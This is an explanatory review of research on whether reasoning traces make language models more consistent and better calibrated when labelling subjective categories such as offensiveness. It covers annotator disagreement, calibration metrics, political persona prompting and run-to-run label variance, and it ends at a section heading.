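# Do reasoning traces make language models more consistent and better calibrated on subjective labels such as offensiveness?

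## What do consistency and calibration mean when people disagree about the right label?

Text classification is the task of giving each piece of text a label from a fixed list, and researchers and online platforms now often use large language models for it. Anyone can check some labels, such as whether a message is in Portuguese. Subjective classification means assigning labels on which informed people can reasonably disagree, such as hate speech, sarcasm and emotion. Offensiveness is the usual example. Whether a tweet is offensive depends on both the tweet and the reader, so two careful readers can disagree without either being wrong.

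Many current models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they give a label. Whether this helps depends on whether the goal is to give the same label on two runs, to match the label most people chose, or to show a sensible amount of doubt. A model can do any one of these without the others, and understanding how they differ requires knowing where the "right" labels come from.

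### Where the labels come from

Offensiveness labels come from people, who are usually paid. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, built the MD-Agreement dataset from 10,753 English tweets from 2020 about Covid-19, the US elections and Black Lives Matter. Five native speakers from the US, hired through the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk, marked each tweet as offensive or not. Every batch of five tweets included one check tweet whose label three expert linguists had already agreed on. If a worker got the check tweet wrong, the researchers discarded that worker's labels for the whole batch. They also excluded workers whose accuracy on the check tweets fell below 70%.

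Even after that checking, the five workers were unanimous on only 42% of the tweets. They split four to one on 29% and three to two on 28.5%. These figures don't measure how often Americans disagree about tweets in general, because the researchers oversampled contentious ones. Five automatic classifiers voted on a large pool of tweets and were unanimous on about 92% of them. The researchers then took equal numbers of tweets on which the classifiers were unanimous, split four to one and split three to two.

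The Gab Hate Corpus had fewer annotators. *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2022) describes 27,665 posts collected from Gab, a social network known for its extremist users. At least three annotators checked each post for hateful rhetoric, using a coding guide that drew on legal definitions, earlier typologies, psychology and sociology. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) reports that just 18 people produced all 86,529 annotations, an average of 3.13 per post. So for most posts the share of annotators who saw hate can only be zero, a third, two thirds or one, which makes it a coarse measure of disagreement.

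*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) is the standard resource for emotions. It contains about 58,000 Reddit comments, each labelled from a list of 27 emotions and a neutral option. Three raters read each comment, and two more read it if no two of the first three agreed on any emotion. Raters could pick several emotions, but only ones they were reasonably confident about. All 82 were native English speakers from India, and they couldn't see who wrote a comment or which forum it came from.

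An item's human label distribution is the share of annotators who chose each label. It always describes a particular pool of annotators. A panel from Delhi and a panel from Ohio might well divide differently over the same Reddit joke.

### Why annotators disagree, and what a majority vote throws away

*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) examines 2,574 MD-Agreement tweets on which the workers disagreed. A trained linguist assigned each tweet the most likely reason for the disagreement. Subjectivity, which includes differences in personal beliefs and in tolerance for threats and swearing, accounted for 1,699 tweets, about two thirds. For example, some readers take "2nd wave about to be a bitch" as an insult and others as a forecast. Ambiguous wording, such as sarcasm, metaphor or a rhetorical question, accounted for 503. Another 360 lacked information, typically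 because the tweet had been taken out of a thread and readers couldn't tell who "this guy" was. Carelessness accounted for only 12, probably largely because of the strict quality checks.

These figures are an informed guess, since nobody asked the annotators to explain their labels. About 40% of the tweets got more than one reason for the disagreement. When a second linguist coded 200 of them, the two linguists agreed only moderately on the reasons (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

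Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) provide firmer evidence that beliefs matter in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their attitudes. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.51). For political conservatism the correlation was −0.37. Yet the same groups were *more* likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic, so people seem to be strict about different things. A follow-up with 173 annotators and 571 posts found associations in the same direction for anti-Black posts. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) found that age and personality were also related to how 170 annotators labelled hate speech.

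Dataset builders have traditionally given each item the label that most of its annotators chose. In MD-Agreement, this overrules about 17% of all individual judgements, spread over 58% of the tweets. A tweet that three of five annotators found offensive gets the same label as one that all five found offensive. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues point out that, because different annotators see different posts, two posts containing the same phrase can get opposite labels depending on who labelled them. Majority voting also outvotes annotators with relevant but uncommon experience.

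The majority label in a close vote can also depend on which annotators happen to be chosen. If 60% of all potential annotators would call a post offensive, a random panel of five would still return a "not offensive" majority about 32% of the time. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by using the individual votes, which all three datasets preserve, but *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) notes that most earlier work with GoEmotions used only the aggregated labels.

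### How a model arrives at its label

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the model has to give a label straight away, it makes the whole judgement in one step. It might, for example, assign 70% to "offensive" and 30% to "not offensive". The software can then take the more likely label or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

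Chain-of-thought prompting changes the instruction without changing the model. The user tells an ordinary instruction-tuned model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Such a model has been trained to follow instructions and suit human preferences. It might write a few sentences about whom the post targets and whether the tone is joking, and then predict the label from text that includes those sentences.

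A reasoning model differs in its training, which usually relies on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code, and the training strengthens the patterns of reasoning that led to correct answers. Afterwards, the model produces a long trace without being asked. Offensiveness has no automatic checker, so when the model labels a tweet, it applies patterns of reasoning learned on problems with a single right answer. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) suspected that this would be a handicap. The reasoning models they tested did predict how human annotators would split less accurately than ordinary models on the most divisive items.

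Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is trickier than it sounds, because two models usually differ in a dozen ways besides reasoning. Ni and colleagues handled this by pairing models that grew out of the same base. They set DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for instance, against Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and gave the Llama model the task both with and without chain-of-thought prompting. (The "distill" models learned by imitating the traces of the full DeepSeek-R1, so they got their RLVR second-hand.)

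Researchers also need to know how sure a model is. They can read the probability of the label token, run the prompt repeatedly and count how often each label comes up, or ask the model for a percentage. These methods don't measure quite the same thing, and the method used can vary with the type of model. *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025), which tested how models judge political tweets, ran its reasoning models five times per item but took label probabilities from its smaller non-reasoning ones. Label frequencies over five runs can only change in steps of 20 percentage points, while a token probability can take any value, so some of the apparent difference in confidence between two such models could come from the method.

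### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Repeatability is how often a model gives the same label when the same prompt runs again. It is useful in a labelling tool but doesn't measure whether the labels are good, since a model that calls everything offensive is perfectly repeatable. In *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested models of the GPT-4o and Llama 3 generation on MD-Agreement. On tweets where the human annotators split three to two, the models' labels agreed across repeated runs with a kappa above 0.75. But GPT-4o matched the human majority on only 60% of those tweets, compared with 94% of the unanimous ones.

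When five human annotators split three to two on a tweet, one picked at random agrees with the majority exactly 60% of the time, because three of the five form the majority. A 60% agreement rate on these tweets therefore matches that of a random annotator, even though it sounds close to a coin flip.

Stability, unlike repeatability, means that the label stays the same when the prompt changes in a way that shouldn't matter, such as a reworded instruction or a translation. A model could give the same answer on a hundred runs of one prompt but a different answer when the prompt says "rude" instead of "offensive", and rerunning the original prompt would never reveal this. Some of these flips are defensible, because "rude" and "offensive" don't mean quite the same thing, and the nearest Polish or Spanish words aren't exact equivalents either.

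Most studies define accuracy as agreement with the majority label. When one label is rare, a model can score well on accuracy by always choosing the other. By majority vote, 69% of MD-Agreement tweets are not offensive, so a model that always answers "not offensive" is 69% accurate. Many studies therefore report macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each label equal weight. The same model's macro-F1 is about 0.41.

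Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often its labels are correct *by a stated standard*. If a model labels 100 posts with 90% confidence, about 90 of the labels should turn out correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

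ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Zero is a perfect score, but a model can reach it without distinguishing one tweet from another. The model that always answers "not offensive" has zero calibration error on MD-Agreement if it gives 69% confidence every time.

Distributional alignment is how close the label shares that a model predicts are to the human label distribution. If p is the share of annotators who call a post offensive and p̂ is the share the model predicts, the absolute distance on that post is |p − p̂|, which researchers average over all the posts. The lazy model does score poorly on this measure. Its 69% confidence amounts to predicting that 31% of annotators will call each tweet offensive, and on MD-Agreement that differs from the actual share by 0.28 on average.

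The variance, p(1 − p), measures how divided the annotators are. It is 0 when all five agree, 0.16 for a four-to-one split and 0.24 for three to two, and it peaks at 0.25 when opinion divides evenly. Ni and colleagues correlate the human variance with the model's predicted variance across posts to test whether the model predicts which posts people will disagree about. They also report the absolute distance because each measure misses errors that the other detects. If 20% of people find a post offensive and the model predicts 80%, the variances match exactly but the prediction is backwards. The absolute distance can miss errors about which post is more divisive. If the human shares for two posts are 0.33 and 0.40, a model that predicts 0.40 and 0.33 is closer on average than one that predicts 0.15 and 0.40, even though only the second model correctly identifies the more divisive post.

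A system can correctly predict the share of annotators who chose each label and still be wrong about individuals. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that scored systems separately on predicting these shares and on predicting each named annotator's label. A system could correctly predict a three-to-two split but mistake two people in the majority for the dissenters, and so mislabel four of the five annotators.

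### Ten posts and two models

Suppose that each of ten posts has five annotators, three of whom label it "offensive" and two "not offensive". Models A and B both label every post offensive, A with 100% confidence and B with 60%. This example extends one that Ni and colleagues use.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Label on all ten posts | offensive | offensive |
| Confidence | 100% | 60% |
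| Accuracy against the majority label | 100% | 100% |
| Calibration error against the majority label | 0 | 0.4 |
| Distance from the human shares | 0.4 | 0 |

Both models choose the majority label on all ten posts, but which one is better calibrated depends on the target. If the majority label is the truth, Model A's 100% confidence is correct and Model B is badly underconfident, because it was right every time with only 60% confidence. If the target is the share of people who chose each label, Model B matches it exactly and Model A is 40 percentage points too high on every post.

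Posts where annotators split three to two are the extreme case. Across all of MD-Agreement, a model that always gave the majority label with full confidence would differ from the human shares by 0.17 on average, and a model that reproduced the shares exactly would have a calibration error of 0.17 against the majority label. Both figures are lower than the 0.4 for three-to-two posts because unanimous tweets add no error.

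Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, ran this kind of test on real data. They used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judge whether one sentence follows from another, on items that an earlier, smaller panel had found borderline. They scored an "oracle" whose predictions were the human shares, meaning the proportion of people who chose each label. Against the majority label, the oracle's calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary trained classifier that got a quarter of the labels wrong. They then applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, a standard correction that softens a model's probabilities after training. RoBERTa's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

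Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, shows that when researchers use a cut-off to turn probabilities into yes-or-no labels, as a majority vote does, a model whose probabilities are all exactly right can still have a positive calibration error that more data won't remove. In one simulation the error was 0.1151 with 500 examples and remained with 10,000. Leznik instead compares the model's average prediction in each bin with the average share, rather than with the fraction of positive labels. On the ten posts, this gives Model A an error of 0.4 and Model B an error of 0. Because this measure still averages within bins, a model that predicts 50% for two posts with true shares of 20% and 80% gets a perfect score, even though its post-by-post distance is 0.3.

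The problem is mainly in what counts as correct, not in the formula for ECE. If the formula stays the same but one randomly chosen annotator per post decides the correct label, then over many such posts Model B's label is right 60% of the time, which matches its confidence, and Model A is overconfident by 0.4.

Five votes give only a rough estimate of the human shares. A three-to-two result is statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from roughly 15% to 95%, so Model B's perfect score means only that it matches those five people. Baan and colleagues concede that most datasets have too few annotations per item for reliable shares, and they urge researchers to collect more.

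*Express Your Doubts* (2025) also objects in principle, arguing that defining calibration as matching annotator shares ignores differences between domains. Where a question has a true answer and people's mistakes are independent, the majority is much more likely to be right than its share of the vote suggests. If each person has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 101 people is right about 98% of the time, so 60% confidence in the majority's answer would be far too low.

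That seems correct for factual questions, and it sometimes applies to offensiveness too. When annotators disagree because a tweet is missing its thread, the thread might settle the matter, and a model that could see it would have good reason to be more confident than the panel. The point applies much less when annotators disagree because they hold different views about swearing or race, since there may be nothing further to find out. By the linguist's coding of MD-Agreement, about two thirds of the contested tweets are of this kind. A claim that reasoning makes a model "better calibrated" on such labels is therefore incomplete unless it says whether the target is the majority label, the share of annotators who chose each label, or some other standard such as a platform's written rules.

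## Do reasoning models judge offensiveness consistently from different political viewpoints?

A platform might want to know how a conservative would judge a tweet that most progressives don't find offensive, or the reverse, rather than what the majority thinks. The easy way to find out is a persona prompt, an instruction to judge a text as a described person would. In *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025), Dzmitry Pihulski and Jan Kocoń gave such prompts to eight models and concluded that reasoning makes judgements of offensiveness more consistent and more sensitive to ideology.

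In three languages, two large reasoning models gave offensiveness labels that differed clearly between political personas, while the labels from five models without reasoning hardly differed. It's much less clear that reasoning caused this difference, and nobody compared the labels with those of people who hold these political views.

### Twelve imaginary readers

Pihulski and Kocoń took 300 tweets about the 2020 US elections from the MD-Agreement dataset and translated them into Polish and Russian with DeepL, a commercial translation service. About 7% of the translations had errors, mostly because DeepL had stopped after the first sentence. The researchers corrected these by hand and dropped three tweets that were too ambiguous to translate, which left 297.

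Each model judged every tweet as four personas: a far-right conservative, a moderate conservative, a centrist and a progressive. Each persona had a name, age, sex, nationality and short description of their outlook. The personas were American in the English prompts, Polish in the Polish ones and Russian in the Russian ones, which made twelve personas in total and 3,564 prompts per model.

The American moderate conservative is Linda Carter, aged 38, who dislikes extreme rhetoric from both sides and "might label overtly vulgar or conspiratorial tweets as offensive, even from the right". That phrase is nearly a labelling rule, which a model could follow without knowing anything about moderate conservatives, so the experiment partly tests how well a model follows a written description. The wording of the description probably matters too. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) reports that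 adding a demographic profile changed up to 80% of a model's predictions on subjective tasks, and that the effect varied widely with the phrasing and the model.

Three of the eight models reasoned before answering: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini and Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model whose reasoning mode users can switch on or off. The other five were DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-4B with its reasoning switched off, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B. All eight are old by late-2026 standards.

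The reasoning models couldn't be set to a temperature of zero, so Pihulski and Kocoń ran each prompt five times and used the most common label. For the small models without reasoning, they used the label with the higher probability.

### Two scores built from correlations

For each imaginary reader, a model labels every tweet 1 for offensive or 0 for not offensive. The researchers calculated the correlation between every pair of readers' labels. A correlation of 1 means two readers flagged exactly the same tweets, 0 means their labels were unrelated, and a negative value means one tended to flag tweets that the other did not.

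They then sorted the correlations into blocks. Block C_ij holds the nine correlations between persona i in the three languages and persona j in the three languages. Four personas give ten blocks, of which four compare a persona with itself and six compare two different personas. The two scores are:

Cross-language consistency = 1,000 × the average of Var(C_ij) over all ten blocks

Group differentiation = 1,000 × the variance of the six averages Mean(C_ij), where i and j are different personas

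Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A low consistency score is good and means that changing the language barely affects how the personas relate to each other. A high differentiation score is good and means that some pairs of personas agree much more than other pairs.

| Model | Reasoning | Prompts kept | Cross-language consistency (lower is better) | Group differentiation (higher is better) |
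|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 90.7% | 3.92 | 100.03 |
| o4-mini | yes | 90.7% | 4.85 | 89.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 77.4% | 22.20 | 32.23 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | no | 100% | 12.32 | 8.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 100% | 15.31 | 1.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | no | 100% | 28.29 | 3.46 |
| Qwen3-4B | no | 100% | 33.43 | 4.77 |
| Mistral 7B | no | 100% | 65.64 | 1.37 |

Group differentiation measures how uneven the agreement between personas is, not how far apart they are. If a model's four personas gave unrelated labels, so that all six average correlations were 0, its score would be 0, the same as for a model that ignores the persona and gives the same labels for all four. A score near 100 only requires one persona to differ from three that largely agree with one another. If the far-right persona had a correlation of 0 with each of the others, and those three had correlations of 0.7 with one another,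 the score would be 122.5.

DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini judged offensiveness differently for different political personas, but most of the difference was between the far right and everyone else. The far-right persona's correlations with the other personas ran from −0.37 to 0.33, and the lowest were with the progressive. Moderate conservatives and centrists were hard to tell apart, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.85. Within a single persona, the correlations between languages were mostly above 0.8. DeepSeek-V3 separated the personas less. Its lowest correlation between any two personas was 0.41, and its far-right labels matched its progressive ones about as well as they matched its own far-right labels in another language.

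The consistency score has a different problem, which is that language and nationality always changed together. A low score could mean that translation didn't change the model's judgments, which is good, or that the model ignored the difference between an American and a Russian, which may not be. A Russian centrist and an American one could easily disagree about a tweet on Donald Trump. Pihulski and Kocoń describe the large reasoning models as more sensitive to cultural variation, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that language and nationality had minimal effect on the labels.

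For the same persona and tweet, DeepSeek-R1's label changed between languages on only about 8–9% of tweets, and o4-mini's rate was similar. Labels can differ much more often than this and still be positively correlated. DeepSeek-R1's labels for the English-language progressive and the Polish moderate conservative had a correlation of 0.27 but differed on 117 of 252 tweets (46%).

### How much of this comes from reasoning?

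All three reasoning models separated the personas more than any of the five without reasoning. But GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3, neither of which reasoned, were more consistent across languages than Qwen3-8B, which did. On these figures, reasoning might help a model tell personas apart, but it isn't enough to make a small model consistent.

The models aren't well matched either. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are the closest to a fair comparison, since both were trained from the same base model, but their later training differed in more than reasoning. The researchers could have run a cleaner test by comparing Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off. They left it on throughout and compared the model with Qwen3-4B, which has half as many parameters.

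When the five runs of a reasoning model split three to two, Pihulski and Kocoń excluded the prompt as too uncertain to label. This removed 9.3% of prompts for DeepSeek-R1, 9.3% for o4-mini and 22.6% for Qwen3-8B. They removed no prompts for the other five models. The reasoning models' results therefore leave out the tweets they labeled least consistently, and those labels are the most likely to flip when the language changes.

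Aggregating runs also makes the labels more consistent. Suppose a model calls a tweet offensive in 80% of runs. The majority of five runs will call it offensive 94% of the time, and discarding three-to-two splits raises this to 99% of the remaining labels. The majority vote alone doesn't make the comparison unfair, because taking the more probable label from the other models also removes their randomness. But anyone who runs o4-mini once per tweet will get noisier labels than those in the table.

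The exclusions make the reasoning models look better, but they probably don't explain the whole result. As a rough worst case, suppose that half the labels are "offensive" and that every excluded label was a coin flip. Restoring the excluded prompts would then shrink DeepSeek-R1's correlations by between 9% and 18%, depending on whether the same tweets produced unstable labels for different readers. If a typical correlation within a persona was 0.85, the consistency score would worsen from 3.92 to about 6 to 9, and group differentiation would drop from 100 to about 70 or 80. DeepSeek-V3 would still be behind on both, at 15.31 and 1.58, and the gap in differentiation is far too large for the exclusions alone to explain.

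The rule for excluding prompts was also shakier than it looks. The researchers estimated the chance p that a model would answer "offensive" from the share p̂ of the five runs that did, and put a 90% Wald confidence interval around it:

p̂ ± 1.645 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / 5 )

They kept a prompt if the interval for the share of "offensive" answers lay entirely on one side of 0.5. When four of the five answers are "not offensive", the interval runs from 0 to 0.49, so the prompt narrowly qualifies. When all five answers are the same, the interval has zero width, which implies that the model would never answer differently. Yet a model that answers "offensive" in 20% of runs will give five straight "not offensive" answers about a third of the time.

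The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that works better with small samples, is 0 to 0.35 when none of the five runs produce the answer "offensive". When one run does, the interval is about 0.05 to 0.56, which includes 0.5. With this interval, the researchers' rule would also have excluded the four-to-one splits and kept only the unanimous prompts. The labels in the table would not change, but "certain" overstates how much confidence the five runs support for many of them.

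The language of the reasoning traces suggests another explanation for the consistency. The prompts were split equally among English, Russian and Polish, but DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in English for 86% of them, in Russian for 14% and never in Polish. Qwen3-8B used English for 62.8%, Russian for 33.0% and Polish for 4.2%. For o4-mini, the researchers retrieved only 253 short summaries from 17,820 responses, all in English. A model that reasons in English about a Polish tweet has in effect translated it before judging it, which would make its labels agree across languages whether or not the reasoning was any good. DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than Qwen3-8B and used English more, but these are only two models, and they differ greatly in size. Forcing the same model to reason in Polish would be a better test.

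Models can also distinguish between political personas without a reasoning trace. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six instruction-tuned models answer the 62-item Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented personas. For each model, they used the answers to pick 400 personas at the political extremes, then had the model label hateful content as each of them.

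When Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, judged posts attacking political groups, its personas flagged attacks on their own side more often than opposing personas did. Left-wing personas flagged 61% of the posts attacking left-wingers, while right-wing personas flagged 41%. For posts attacking right-wingers, left-wing personas flagged 63% and right-wing personas flagged 76%. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, left-wing personas flagged more posts than right-wing personas did, regardless of the target.

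Civelli and colleagues chose personas that had already pushed the model to an extreme and used posts that directly targeted political groups, so it isn't surprising that they found more separation between viewpoints than DeepSeek-V3 showed on ordinary election tweets. Their results still show that a model can judge from a political viewpoint without reasoning. Model size also seems to matter, at least within the Llama family.

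### Is the separation accurate or a stereotype?

Pihulski and Kocoń didn't use the human labels that come with the tweets, so they didn't measure accuracy or calibration. Even with those labels, they couldn't have checked whether the personas were realistic, because MD-Agreement identifies its annotators only by anonymous numbers. That check would require labels from people whose politics are known.

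In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), a study with 375 participants, Republicans, Democrats and Independents labelled responses to LGBTQ+ news differently, and models given no persona produced labels closer to those of the Democrats and Independents. Sap and colleagues found that conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive, but only in their follow-up study, not in the 15-post survey.

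Demographic labels may not be very informative. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, analysed about 220,000 annotations from five offensive-language datasets. Demographic traits explained less of the variation in how well models matched people than text difficulty, annotators' general sensitivity and agreement within groups did. If real groups' judgments overlap heavily, a model that predicts large differences between groups could be less accurate than one that predicts small differences.

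*Testing LLMs' Sensitivity to Sociodemographics in Offensive Speech Detection* (Draetta, Lo and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the check needed for the four personas. They took 3,094 individual judgements from the data of Sap and colleagues, along with each annotator's gender, race and political leaning, and asked five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict the judgements. The personas made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same label with the full profile and with no profile in 97.5% of cases, and the small gains in accuracy weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

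When the persona changed a label, the change wasn't always sensible. One post called America "trash" and blamed immigrants, and all the annotators found it offensive. Without a persona, Llama also labeled the post offensive and called it xenophobic. Given the annotator's race and politics, Llama labeled it not offensive and called it a political statement.

Draetta and colleagues also compared asking for the explanation before the label with asking for it afterwards, but only in prompts without personas. Explaining first raised macro-F1 from 0.58 to 0.68 for Ministral and from 0.49 to 0.54 for the DeepSeek model, lowered it from 0.55 to 0.49 for Gemma, and hardly changed it for Qwen and Llama. They suggest combining personas with reasoning models. That would be the right next experiment, ideally with reasoning switched on and off in the same model.

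There is direct evidence that race and gender personas exaggerate real differences between groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with real groups of annotators, using 1,500 Reddit comments for the offensiveness task. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did. Telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black person raised its ratings by 0.080, about 50% more than the real difference. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above the average, but the "woman" persona raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

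These shifts made the predictions worse. With the Black persona, the instruction-tuned models' predictions were further from Black annotators' ratings than with no persona, and the profile of a Black woman worsened them the most. A test that only measured whether the personas produced different labels would have counted these shifts as a success. The results show why the distance between DeepSeek-R1's far-right persona and its other personas can't be taken as evidence of understanding. They don't show that the far-right persona is a caricature, because Occhipinti and colleagues had the models answer without reasoning and didn't study political groups.

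The evidence on politics comes mostly from opinion surveys, and it also suggests that models exaggerate political differences. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, as people with given demographics and politics. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The larger models' answers were at least as stereotyped as the smallest model's.

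Newer models still have this problem. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones. The highest figure came from GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest of their three models, which they ran at low reasoning effort. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers too coherent, so its figure isn't entirely comparable with those of the other two models. But all three exaggerated both the differences between Democrats and Republicans and the similarities within each party.

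A model that has learned an exaggerated picture of partisans' attitudes to banks probably hasn't learned an accurate picture of how they judge tweets. Partisans may well differ more, though, over an insult to their own candidate than over banks.

In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) told three models to think in character while classifying 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hateful. They measured agreement between personas within categories such as age, religion and race using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between political personas was the lowest or tied for lowest in all three models: 0.81 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.57 for Mistral-Medium and 0.52 for Qwen3-32B.

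One post marvelled at how white South Africans "look corporate in their swimming costumes". Answering as a left-wing reader, GPT-OSS reasoned that such a person is probably sensitive to racism and stereotyping, and called the post offensive. Answering as a right-wing reader, it called the post normal. The left-wing trace is itself stereotyping, since it reasons from a generalisation about the group to a label, though the written reasoning may not have produced that label. The persona with no formal education was stereotyped too, and began by saying that it "ain't never been to school much". A stereotype can still give the right answer if the group does tend to react that way, but Yang and colleagues couldn't check this for political groups because they had no political information about the annotators. They did compare personas with real age and ethnic groups and found no consistent improvement,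 but on movie reviews and commonsense questions rather than hate speech.

The studies that switch reasoning on and off within the same model have mixed results on whether it makes a persona more like the people it describes. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that, when models simulated individual survey respondents, turning on thinking raised the correlation with the real answers by 0.073 for Qwen 3 and 0.036 for Gemma 4, but made no significant difference for Ministral 3. With thinking on, Qwen 3 took 21 times as long per prediction. *OmniSimulator* (2026) found little or no consistent gain from the same switch when several Qwen3 models predicted real users' behaviour from their past activity, and some models did slightly worse.

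In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested models on toxicity, which is much closer to offensiveness. They asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of each group. For women's judgements, a single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

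Reasoning didn't reliably help, and it could make the estimates considerably worse. In four pairs of otherwise matched models, the estimates for non-binary people shifted away from the true figures when native reasoning was switched on. Amin and colleagues read the traces and attributed the shift mainly to what they call criterion drift, in which the model stops estimating how many people in the group would object and starts checking the comment against a definition of toxicity. If the same thing happens with political personas, reasoning could make the labels steadier by replacing the reader's viewpoint with a rule. We don't know whether it does, and they specifically warn against extending their results to political orientation without a separate test.

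## Does a model that reasons give the same label twice?

A model run twice on the same post may give two different labels. Reasoning could reduce this variation by leading the model to the same considerations each time, or increase it by adding more steps at which the runs can diverge. On questions with right answers, reasoning mostly reduces the variation. For subjective labels, few studies have changed only the amount of reasoning, and they don't show a reliable gain in consistency. In one of them, GPT-5's ratings were most repeatable when it reasoned least.

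### Where the variation comes from

A model that answers directly makes at most one random choice, the label itself. A model that reasons first also draws each token of its trace at random. Early choices can matter a lot because the model builds on them in the rest of the trace. One run might open by treating "nice one, genius" as an insult and another by treating it as teasing between friends, and each will probably go on to develop the reading it started with.

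A short calculation separates the two sources of randomness. Let q be the chance that the model labels the post offensive once it has written a particular trace. The overall chance of "offensive", p, is the average of q over all the traces the model might write. If "offensive" counts as 1 and "not offensive" as 0, the variance of the label is p(1 − p). Writing E for the average over traces:

p(1 − p) = (E[q] − E[q²]) + (E[q²] − p²) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q)

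The variance within traces, E[q(1 − q)], is the randomness that remains after the model finishes reasoning. The variance between traces, Var(q), measures how much the label depends on which trace the model wrote. Two independent runs agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), so agreement falls as the total variance, p(1 − p), rises.

Suppose that a trace takes a hostile reading of a post with probability 0.7, after which the model answers "offensive" with probability 0.98. Otherwise the trace takes a friendly reading, and the probability of "offensive" is only 0.05. Then:

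Overall chance of "offensive" = 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.70

Variance within traces = 0.7 × 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.028

Variance between traces = 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.98 − 0.05)² = 0.182

About 87% of the variance comes from differences between reasoning traces. By the time the model gives its label, it assigns nearly all the probability to that label, but two runs give the same label only 58% of the time.

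| Method | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|
| Write a new trace, then draw the label at random | 58% |
| Write a new trace, then take the likelier label | 58% |
| Keep the same trace and draw the label again | 94% |
| No trace, draw "offensive" with a 70% chance | 58% |
| No trace, take the likelier label | 100% |

Always taking the likelier label at the final step doesn't make the reasoning model's label more repeatable, because the trace has already determined it. The direct answer becomes the same every time, but it isn't a better judgement, because the rule only hides the model's 70 to 30 split. Reasoning makes a randomly drawn label more repeatable only if it moves p closer to 0 or 1. If 95% of the traces took the hostile reading, two runs would agree 88% of the time.

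Users often can't remove the randomness from a reasoning model. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) notes that most reasoning models don't let users vary the temperature. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, reports that Anthropic's interface didn't allow a temperature of zero when Claude was thinking. Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers from a hosted model. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most providers either offer no control over the random seed or don't keep results fixed when their infrastructure changes.

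Temperature can account for much of the variation a study measures. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested models that score essays and found that between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variance came from using a temperature of 0.7 instead of zero. If a study compares a reasoning model at its default temperature with an ordinary model at zero, some of the difference in consistency can therefore come from temperature.

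### How often models repeat subjective labels

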